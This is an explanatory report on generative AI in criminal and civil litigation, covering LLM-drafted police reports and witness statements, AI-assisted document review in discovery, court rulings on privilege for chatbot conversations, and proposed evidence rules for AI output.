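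Axon replies to critics that the officer must review, edit and approve every report and remains responsible for it, and that the original recording is still available. It has also adjusted the underlying model to be less creative. Making word choice less random probably reduces made-up details but doesn't eliminate them, because the most likely words can still be wrong.

### What one added sentence can do to a case

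Calder and colleagues examined what could happen to a case after such an error by matching their 15 police tasks with 17 risks and working out 42 examples of possible effects. Seven of the risks concern the tool's output, such as omissions and bias. The other ten concern what people type into the tool and how they build, test and maintain it. The examples show what could go wrong in England and Wales, but they don't show how often it does.

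The street robbery can illustrate their two main warnings. Suppose first that the case is weak. The victim saw the robber for a second in the dark, and the only other evidence is that the suspect lives nearby. The LLM adds the sentence "I had a clear view of his face." A prosecutor who might have dropped the case now sees a usable identification and charges the suspect. The suspect's lawyer reads the same sentence and may advise him to plead guilty.

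Suppose the case is sound. Police found the victim's bag in the suspect's flat an hour after the robbery, and footage shows him cycling away with it. The LLM adds to her statement that he threatened her with a knife. At trial she says she never saw one. The defence suggests that she invented the knife and asks what else she invented, and a jury that should have convicted may begin to doubt her.

Correcting the draft before she signs does not fully solve the problem. According to Calder and colleagues, police should still list the faulty draft as unused material, and the defence could argue that the victim changed her story after first mentioning a knife. An audio recording would quickly disprove that. Without one, her credibility may depend on whether the officer can convince a jury that the software made a mistake.

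Some other risks arise even when the LLM invents nothing. If an LLM removes swearing or rewords a threat, it may delete the words that prove the offence. Two officers who describe the same arrest may receive nearly identical reports, and the defence can then accuse them of collusion. Even a long series of careful corrections could make it look as if the police tried to shape a witness's account.

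### Statements written to persuade

An LLM can also produce a misleading statement because an officer asks for one. *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 22 September 2026, concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to offences including causing serious injury and threatening someone with a blade. Before his sentencing, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked it for a victim personal statement, which describes how a crime has affected the victim. Dolan and Hill (2026) report in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" version possible, and for one that would place the offence in a higher category of harm and bring the longest sentence.

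The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said nobody should rely on a statement prepared in this way in a criminal case. It did not reduce the 44-month sentence, because the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric. The judge had used only two facts from it, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. She had mentioned both in her interview.

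The barristers Dolan and Hill argue that the officer was at fault and that AI was only the means. That seems right, since an officer could write a manipulative statement by hand. A check for hallucinations would not have caught the manipulation, because the statement drew on things the victim really said. But the prompt left written evidence of what the officer was trying to do, which an officer who exaggerates by hand does not leave. This is a good reason to keep the whole interaction log with the finished statement.

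A separate investigation in Derbyshire could affect many more cases. In June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary announced that it was criminally investigating an officer for allegedly using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases (Police Professional, *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, 2026). The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice. Thorne wrote in August that the detective was alleged to have told a chatbot to produce paperwork that would influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions were under review. Nobody had been charged by then, and the allegations remain unproven.

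In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. It is unclear whether this is the same officer.

By then Police.AI, the national centre for AI in policing, had already told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including preparing court statements. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported the instruction in early June. Alex Murray, who heads Police.AI, said forces needed to slow down and have the tools properly assessed first.

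Despite the pause, Police.AI is developing its own software to prepare and check case files, with pilots beginning in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Central testing makes sense, because Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found forces duplicating each other's development work. The rollout date would be easier to defend if Police.AI published the maximum error rate it will allow in tools that forces use.

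### Labels, certificates and first drafts

An Arizona court was not satisfied by a label disclosing the use of AI in a police report. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper arrested a driver near Phoenix on suspicion of drink-driving. The trooper's report alleged a speed of 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol and open containers in the car. It ended with a note that an AI tool called Truleo had assisted but that the content reflected the officer's own observations.

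Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, could not tell how much of the arrest report's narrative AI had written, so he declined to find probable cause, the reasonable basis that American police need for an arrest, and released the driver. The prosecution could still continue (ABC News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). At such an early hearing, a court may have little more than the officer's written account, so doubts about who wrote it matter a great deal.

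The state police require troopers to compare an AI draft with body-camera footage and correct any errors, and a supervisor must also review it. The trooper may have followed these rules, but Fenzel could not tell from the note at the end of the report.

On 10 November, Maricopa County prosecutors emailed police agencies a suggested disclosure. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reported on the email, and *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), from the local site Focal News, describes its wording. Officers would declare that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation. The prosecutors admitted they did not yet know exactly what judges expected.

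This wording suits an officer who writes a report and asks an LLM to correct the grammar, but not one who uses Draft One, which selects what to include from the audio and generates the first version. An officer who signed the prosecutors' declaration for a Draft One report would misdescribe the software's role. A standard paragraph also can't show how much the AI contributed to a particular report, which was Fenzel's question.

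AI was not decisive in Fenzel's second case. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, used Draft One for a report on a woman accused of holding a knife in front of a relative's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for aggravated assault, mainly because the report described no specific threat and no movement towards the relative. He allowed two lesser charges but gave the report limited weight because it contained little information about the use of AI.

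Two American states passed more detailed rules in 2025. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on a report that contains AI-generated content, and the author must certify that he or she has checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, also covers the drafts:

| Jurisdiction | Label on the document | Officer's certificate | First AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Required | The author has reviewed the report for accuracy | No specific duty to keep it |
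| California | Required, naming each AI program used | The officer has reviewed the report and its facts are true | Police must keep it as long as the final report |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Suggested by prosecutors | The officer takes full responsibility | Not covered by the suggested wording |
| England and Wales | No AI-specific law | The witness signs a declaration of truth | Police should list it as unused material, though practice is unsettled |

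California also requires a record of who used the AI and which footage the draft was based on. A lawyer can then compare the draft with the final report and see, for example, whether the officer removed a knife that the AI had invented. The comparison may also show that an officer approved the draft unchanged.

Draft One did not originally keep those drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that an Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". Police have some reason to worry, because they will have to store and search many more documents, and defence lawyers may spend hours arguing over sentences that no human endorsed. California partly addresses the second problem by providing that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement.

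England and Wales could adopt a similar rule for witnesses. The defence would still receive the faulty draft, because it might show that the software was unreliable or that an officer had steered it. But the defence lawyer could not attribute a detail in the draft, such as a knife, to the victim unless the recording supported it. Storing a few drafts costs little compared with a retrial, and deleting them leaves the court to rely on the officer's memory of what changed.

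### Can the officer and the witness catch the errors?

Nearly every rule and vendor relies on human review. An officer in Hertfordshire argued that a final statement should never misrepresent a witness because both the officer and the witness read it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubted whether a busy officer would notice an error about whether a man had knocked a phone away or taken it.

People easily notice absurd errors like the one in the report about the frog, which led to no arrest, but plausible errors can get past several readers. West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material on whether to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match in November 2025. Copilot described disorder at an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place, and the false information reached the people deciding on the ban. The chief constable later said the force had believed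 the information came from a Google search, so officers may not have known to check for AI errors.

Axon lets police departments test whether officers are paying attention by planting obvious mistakes in their drafts. This can show that an officer read the draft, but not that he would notice a wrong time or a missing "I think". A better test would plant plausible errors, such as a changed eye colour, in statements from recorded mock interviews. Researchers could then count how many of the errors officers found when given different amounts of time, with and without the recording. There appears to be no published study of this kind for police drafts.

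Even a careful officer might miss too many of the errors in AI drafts. Suppose one draft in ten contains an important invented detail and officers catch 80% of these errors. Out of 10,000 statements, 200 would still contain one after the officer's review. Witnesses would catch some of those, but probably not most, because they are likely to miss the same kinds of error as officers. Officers also make mistakes when they write without AI, so a police force would need to know that error rate to tell whether the tool reduces or increases errors.

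Thorne distinguishes between reading an AI document to see whether it looks reasonable and checking it against the evidence. Only checking it against the evidence is much of a safeguard, and that takes longer. Hertfordshire's video calls averaged 43 minutes, so an officer who replayed a whole call would lose any time the software had saved.

Software could make the check quicker by linking each sentence in the draft to the part of the recording that supports it. The officer could then click on "I had a clear view of his face" and find that the victim had not said it. Hertfordshire's officers wanted something similar for the second version of ADA, a page where they could confirm people, places and times before the tool wrote anything. Such links would not show what the draft had left out, so the officer would still need a list of the main points from the interview, preferably one he had made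 himself.

### Remembering before reading

A polished draft may also change the memory of the person who checks it. The Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press that Draft One had included the colour of a getaway car, which he did not remember hearing another officer mention. The detail was useful and apparently correct, but if he later testified about the car, he might not know whether he was remembering the scene or the report. A false detail could enter his memory in the same way.

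One remedy is for officers to record what they remember before they see the draft. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose criticisms Walley and Glasspoole-Bird summarise, points out that a camera captures only part of an event and that an officer's memory is separate evidence. He also values having officers write their own accounts, because an officer who has to explain why he searched someone must think about whether he had a lawful reason, and he may think less about it if software writes the explanation.

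The officer could first dictate the main points in two minutes, covering what he saw, why he acted and what he was unsure about. Police could object to doing the work twice if he had to write a full report instead. Truleo already offers a tool that turns an officer's dictated account into a report. If the department keeps the dictation, a court can compare it with both the draft and the video.

The dictation would sometimes differ from the video, and defence lawyers would use the differences. Honest people make such mistakes under stress, and a court should want to know about them. The case for dictating first is strongest when an officer's perception matters, as in a shooting or a disputed search. A department could reasonably skip it for a routine report of a stolen bicycle. No published experiment appears to have tested whether dictating first protects officers from errors in an AI draft,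 and research on witnesses gives mixed results on whether giving an early account helps them resist later misinformation.

If the police keep the recording of a witness's interview, she does not need to dictate another account, but she does need help checking the draft. If the officer asks only "Is this true?", she may accept any plausible detail, such as a clear view of the robber's face, even if she never mentioned it. Asking "Is there anything here that you didn't tell me?" directs her attention to where each detail came from. If she hesitates over a sentence, the officer can play back that part of the interview before she signs.

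## How is AI used in legal discovery, and are conversations with chatbots protected?

After the robbery victim signs her statement, lawyers have to search it before trial, along with phone downloads, emails and camera footage. Large cases can involve millions of items, and lawyers have used software to sort them for more than a decade. Opponents and police have also begun to ask for parties' and witnesses' conversations with chatbots.

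### What each side must hand over

In a US federal civil case, each party can demand material relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the search would be disproportionate to the needs of the case. In England and Wales, parties must generally disclose documents that damage their own case, and the court limits how far they must search.

In a criminal case, the duty to disclose evidence falls mainly on the prosecution, because the police have gathered most of it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted to the killing for which Brady was sentenced to death. The US Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution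 witness and to evidence that only the police know about. But under *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), prosecutors need not disclose evidence that merely discredits a witness before the defendant pleads guilty, so many defendants never see it.

In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the accused. The outcome of a case can depend on how well police search for this material. When Liam Allan, a student, was charged with rape, an officer looked through a download of the complainant's phone and reported nothing that needed disclosing. The prosecution collapsed in 2017 after police handed over about 40,000 messages from the phone, some of which badly undermined the case.

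### How courts came to accept software review

A court first approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case in New York with about three million emails. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote that lawyers should seriously consider TAR in large cases if it could save substantial legal fees. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* treats that decision and *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) as the foundation of the American case law. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck described it as settled that parties may use TAR if they wish, and he warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches.

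Even when a court permits TAR, an opponent can't necessarily insist on it. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a former city employee wanted the city to use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR would probably work better but refused to order it, because the party that holds the documents normally chooses how to search them.

The High Court in London approved TAR the same year in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*. Removing duplicates had cut more than 17 million files to about 3.1 million, still too many for people to read at a reasonable cost. Both sides agreed to use the software, and Master Matthews found no evidence that it would be less accurate than human review. The Business and Property Courts of England and Wales now expect parties with more than 50,000 documents to explain why if they don't use TAR.

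### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers judge a search by three measures. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search selected. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Elusion is the share of the unselected documents that are relevant.

Suppose a tool selects 100,000 documents from a collection of 1,000,000, and 80,000 of those selected are relevant. Precision is 80%. Reading the other 900,000 would be impractical, so the lawyers read a random sample of 2,000 and find 20 relevant ones. Elusion, the share of unselected documents that are relevant, is therefore about 1%, which means the tool missed roughly 9,000 relevant documents.

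| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the tool | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Left behind (estimated) | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |

The collection contains an estimated 89,000 relevant documents, and the tool found 80,000 of them, so recall is about 90%. But another sample of 2,000 might have contained 14 relevant documents, or 27. The 95% confidence interval for elusion is about 0.6% to 1.5%, which corresponds to between 5,500 and 13,900 missed documents and recall between 85% and 94%. A sample four times as large would make these ranges roughly half as wide.

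A search can have low elusion and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the tool had found only 1,000 relevant documents and missed the same 9,000, elusion would still be 1% but recall would be 10%. A lawyer who hears that "99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant" should ask how many relevant documents there were in total.

### What changes when an LLM does the review

A lawyer using an LLM writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, rather than marking examples as in older TAR, and the model labels each document and gives a reason. In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave published a comparison of the two methods on 45,004 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. The task was to find documents showing compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert then read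 a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant.

| | LLM tool | Older TAR with a review team |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the sample | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (23–35%) | 39.2% (30–48%) |
| Human effort | One lawyer, 18 hours | 24 people, 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that these results, which appear to clearly favor the LLM on recall and cost, come from a test that treated the two methods differently. With the older method, a document counted as found only if the software ranked it highly and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was relevant. The LLM's choices counted without a lawyer's agreement. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' filter to both, recall was 64%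 for the older method and 59.5% for the LLM. Without the filter, it was 97.2% for the older method and 88% for the LLM. The 97.2% figure is less impressive because the older software had passed three quarters of the collection to the reviewers, and no party would want to hand over that much.

Cormack and Grossman also ran a decade-old method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it roughly matched the LLM. They have an interest in that result, though they used open-source code that others can check. At the review team's pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour, 2,000 decisions would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours. The LLM would still need less of a lawyer's time, but the saving is much smaller than the one in the table. The vendor declined to say what its tool would cost on a larger collection.

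More worryingly, the human team's quality check missed its mistakes. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team took a standard sample of its discarded documents, called an elusion sample, and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant material, when the true figure was 64%. The software had found nearly everything, but the contract lawyers then wrongly rejected relevant documents, and an elusion sample does not cover documents that somebody has already reviewed. A court that saw only the team's figure would have thought the search almost perfect. To catch such mistakes, the sample has to come from the whole collection, including the documents that reviewers rejected.

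Even then, someone has to decide which documents are relevant, and careful people disagree. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and he rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. When researchers showed the expert the LLM's reasoning on 151 documents, he reversed his decision on ten and moved six more to borderline. Cameron asks whether the reasoning corrected him or merely persuaded him. We can't tell from the study, because there was no second expert and nobody tested whether the LLM's reasoning could also lead him to reverse a correct decision.

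The results also depend on the prompt. "Emails about sales targets" and "emails that show pressure to meet sales targets" would produce very different sets of documents, and a mistake in the wording affects every document. Redgrave's tool sorted documents into grades of relevance, and it reached 88% recall only when the researchers counted the marginal ones as relevant. It offered only two practical stopping points, whereas older software ranks documents continuously and lets lawyers choose where to stop. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, which makes the result hard to repeat. The opioid litigation was also heavily publicised, so the model may have done better than it would on an obscure dispute.

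An LLM may also label the same document differently on a second run. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that leading models, asked the same hard legal question 20 times, sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other, even with the randomness setting at zero. The test used older models and deliberately difficult questions, so most relevance decisions should be steadier. Borderline documents are the most likely to change labels, and lawyers can measure how often this happens by running a sample twice.

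Summaries are harder to check than labels. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 LLMs on summarising long legal cases and found that they left out facts more often than they invented them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro captured about 64% of the important points in the shortest cases and 48% in the longest. Newer models probably miss less, but a reader still can't tell from a fluent summary what it left out. If the robbery victim texted a friend "I never really saw his face" and the summary says only that she discussed the attack, the prosecutor will not know to open the message. Redgrave's study did not test summaries, although Cameron notes that lawyers already rely on them in live cases.

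### Court orders on LLM review

Winston & Strawn's guide for 2026 found no American authority declaring it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. Judges' orders since then have mostly concerned records and confidentiality.

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, the environmental group's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o as what she called a "sieve" to pick out documents for her to read. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), District Judge Vernon Oliver ruled in November that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions because they helped determine what she read. The group has until 18 December 2026 to disclose them, but it has said that nobody stored the experimental prompts.

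That reasoning suits an expert, whose methods the other side is entitled to test. It is less convincing for lawyers sorting their own client's documents, because a detailed prompt may reveal where they think the case is weak. They could instead disclose the model version, a plain description of what they searched for and the sampling results, and keep the prompts in case of a dispute.

A second group of orders restricts what people may give to an AI system. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a man representing himself in a trademark dispute let OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, read a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. The court's protective order required him to certify security safeguards before submitting such files to an AI. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. A Kansas magistrate judge ruled on 2 December 2026 that giving the agent access was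 enough to breach the order (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The ruling makes sense because the agent had read an expert report from the folder, and the order existed to control who and what could read such files.

### Disclosure by police and prosecutors

Investigators have used AI to review documents for years. Britain's Serious Fraud Office used an AI tool in its Rolls-Royce bribery investigation to search about 30 million documents for legally privileged material. Calder and colleagues expect ordinary police forces to use LLMs to summarise reports, write captions for video frames and rank them by importance, black out private details, and list the points where witness statements agree.

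Searching only for points where witnesses agree favours the prosecution, because the defence needs the contradictions. If one witness to the street robbery describes a tall man and another a short one, a tool that looks only for corroboration will miss the difference. A police force could easily ask the tool to list both agreements and contradictions.

A search that finds 90% of the relevant documents may be acceptable in a contract dispute, where the missed ones probably repeat information in the others. But in a criminal case the whole defence can depend on a single message, and the prosecutor may not know in advance what to look for. An LLM could help because it might flag "I never really saw his face" as important, which a keyword search for "robbery" or "suspect" would miss. However, someone would have to ask it to look for doubts about the identification. The defence is best placed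 to suggest such questions, so prosecutors should invite suggestions before the search and describe afterwards how they carried it out.

### Privilege and work product

Two American rules let people prepare for a legal dispute in private. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it, but courts give much stronger protection to a lawyer's opinions and strategy.

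Sharing a privileged conversation with an outsider generally ends the privilege, but sharing work product ends its protection only if the material goes to an adversary or becomes much more likely to reach one. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges issued opposite rulings on how these rules apply to chatbots.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Anthropic's Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. He included information from his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude, and later gave them the results. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording the conversations.

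In *United States v. Heppner*, District Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read documents that Heppner had created with Claude. Rakoff (2026) gave several reasons why attorney-client privilege did not protect them. Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He also had not used Claude to get advice from his lawyers, since they hadn't told him to use it. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The documents were not work product either, because Heppner had created them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff added that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant or interpreter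 sometimes does.

Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer. The company demanded everything concerning her use of AI in the lawsuit and argued that she had given up any protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) held that the material was work product, which a person representing herself may claim, and that ChatGPT was not an adversary. He called AI programs "tools, not persons". He also found the request late and of little or no relevance.

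Much of the difference comes from the facts. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her thoughts about the case were the legal strategy that the doctrine protects. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The rules also differed, because the federal civil rule that applied in Warner's case expressly covers material prepared by a party. In Heppner's criminal case, Rakoff relied on appeal court decisions that tie the protection to lawyers. The corresponding criminal rule did not help Heppner because agents had seized the documents under a warrant.

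Only one of the two rulings decided whether using a chatbot waives work-product protection, according to The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site. Patti decided that question, but Rakoff did not need to, because he found that Heppner's documents had never been work product. This account is better than the one commentators often give, which is that the judges disagreed about waiver. They do disagree about what a chatbot is. Patti sees it as similar to a word processor, while Rakoff treated Claude as a third party to whom Heppner had disclosed information.

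NDNYFCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from a New York bar association, defends Rakoff's ruling on privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and ask what would happen to a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to a lawyer. Rakoff's exception would probably cover a translator that the lawyer had chosen, but not one that the client used alone the night before a meeting. His argument from the privacy policy would also apply well beyond chatbots, since many email and storage companies reserve some right to disclose what customers store. The better reason for the ruling is that Heppner's lawyers had no part in the conversations.

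Later civil decisions have mostly followed Patti. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, describe three of them:

- In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado protected a worker's AI-assisted analysis but made him name any AI platform to which he had given confidential information. It also barred such information from AI tools unless the provider was contractually forbidden to train on it or disclose it.
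- In *Tate v. Legacy*, the Texas Business Court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company that did have lawyers. It still ordered the company to hand over pages that were not real work product and to list the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT.
- In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York trial court quashed a subpoena that asked OpenAI for everything in a self-represented man's account.

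*Tate* is the hardest to reconcile with *Heppner*, because having a lawyer made no difference in *Tate*. Texas's rule protects material prepared "by or for a party", so the decision may not carry over to criminal cases. A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*). If he challenges the AI ruling, the appeals court could settle the question for federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Until then, a suspect with a lawyer should ask that lawyer before typing anything about the case into a chatbot.

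### Stored logs and deleted chats

Most conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with preparing for a trial, so neither protection applies. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that police and opponents in civil cases have obtained the private chats of a growing number of Americans. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that in December, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT records of the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and ordered their release with most redactions removed.

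A court may also order a company to hand over chats by people who have no connection to the case. News publishers and authors who accuse OpenAI of copying their work asked to see what ChatGPT had told its users. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce millions of conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026 (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*). Removing names protects a user less if she has described her own robbery, street and injuries in the chat.

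In the same litigation, the magistrate judge refused OpenAI's request for the New York Times's records of its own AI use, which ran to more than 80,000 entries. The judge found the records irrelevant to the main issue and estimated that checking them for privilege would take over 1,300 hours and cost about $1 million. In another copyright case, a judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to produce some data on their own AI use but rejected broader requests, as reported in Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

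A deleted chat may still be stored. In May 2025 the court in the OpenAI litigation ordered the company to keep conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until September. Users who had deleted chats had no say. The order protected evidence that might otherwise have disappeared, but it meant storing millions of people's private conversations, nearly all of which were irrelevant to the case. A random sample would have served the publishers suing OpenAI almost as well.

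In US federal civil cases, people who expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If a judge finds that someone destroyed records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that person. Susskind advises lawyers to mention chat histories explicitly when they tell clients what to preserve. This is useful because some chatbots delete conversations automatically, and a client may not think of a chat as a document.

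### When the chats belong to a victim

A robbery victim is in a weaker position than Warner. She is a witness in the criminal case, not a party, so the work-product doctrine will generally not protect her notes or chats. In US federal courts, *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) protects what she tells a licensed therapist about the attack, but she has no comparable protection if she tells a chatbot the same things, even if the chat felt like therapy.

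In US federal criminal cases, a defendant needs a court order to subpoena personal or confidential information about a victim from someone else, such as a chatbot company. The judge must normally notify the victim first so that she can object. The defendant also has to identify particular relevant material and can't just ask for her whole account.

In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal held in *R v Bater-James* (2020) that police should search a complainant's phone only when they have a reasonable line of inquiry, and should look no further than it requires. Under legislation from 2022, officers who rely on a victim's agreement to search her phone must not put undue pressure on her and must tell her in writing what they are looking for and why. The complainant in the halted Lewes trial lost much of the privacy these rules protect after producing screenshots from cloud storage.

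If a robbery victim told a chatbot the next day that she never saw the robber's face, but later identified the defendant, he needs to know about that conversation. He has no claim to her questions about her marriage or her health. Police could ask her to export only the conversations about the robbery, and a judge could read any disputed passages before the defence sees them. The export should include the chatbot's replies as well as her messages.

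## When should a court admit AI output or testimony shaped by AI?

Once lawyers have the robbery victim's conversations with a chatbot, a judge may have to decide what the jury can hear. A party may offer AI output as proof, a statement that AI drafted for a person, or live testimony from a witness whom AI questioned or coached. Judges apply different rules to each:

| What a party offers | Example from the robbery | Main US federal rules | Main rules in England and Wales |
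|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Software's conclusion that the cyclist in the footage is the defendant | Rules 702 and 901 | Expert evidence rules; the presumption that computers work |
| A human statement drafted by AI | The victim's signed statement | Hearsay rules; the right to confront witnesses | Criminal Justice Act 2003; section 78 of PACE |
| Testimony from a witness whom AI influenced | The victim's description of a knife after a chatbot mentioned one | Rules 403 and 602; due process | Section 78 of PACE; the ban on coaching |

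### Software that gives an expert's answer

For decades, courts have accepted simple machine-generated evidence, such as the time printed on a till receipt. The decision is harder when software reaches the kind of conclusion a court would normally hear from an expert. For example, a program might compare an image of a man on a bicycle with photographs of the defendant and report that they show the same person.

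If a video analyst gives that opinion and explains that she relied on the program, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies, so the prosecution must first persuade the judge that her opinion is reliable. The defence can then cross-examine her.

But a police officer who knows nothing about the program could run it and read the result to the jury. Rule 702 governs experts, so it does not clearly apply to him. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button". Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence.

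The officer's evidence would still have to pass the rules on authentication. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate output by describing the process behind it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to believe this, and Rule 902(13) lets it submit a written certificate instead of calling a witness. Suppose the vendor certifies that its program is accurate, but an independent test found it wrong on three in ten night-time images. A reasonable juror could still believe the vendor, so the output would pass Rule 901. A judge applying Rule 702 would weigh the vendor's word against the test and might well exclude the output. The *Texas Law Review* essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines a proposal by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried to abolish Rule 901(b)(9).

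Some state judges have applied reliability tests to AI. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the defence in a Washington murder case offered a phone video that an AI tool had sharpened. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a financial expert in New York had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not recall what he had asked it. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers. They differed by less than half a per cent, but a calculator would have given the same answer each time. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI before offering it, and that a court may need to hold a hearing on its reliability.

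### What Rule 707 would require

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close the gap in federal courts. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if that rule would apply to a person giving the same conclusion. The program's identification of the cyclist would have to meet those requirements even if an ordinary officer presented it.

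After receiving comments, the committee came to prefer a revised draft:

| | Draft of August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" equivalent to expert testimony | AI output equivalent to expert testimony |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Need for an expert | Not stated | An expert must ordinarily explain the system; other proof is enough only in exceptional circumstances |
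| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Required |

Furman's report also includes a draft note advising judges to ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators can get access to it. Tests of a face-matching program on sharp passport photographs would therefore be little help in judging how well it works on images from a dark street. The note also advises judges to ask what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

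If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. A party might still get it admitted by calling an expert to describe the system's training and producing studies that show a low error rate. This exception is sensible because nobody can fully explain how an experienced doctor recognises a disease either, yet courts can still check how often the doctor is right.

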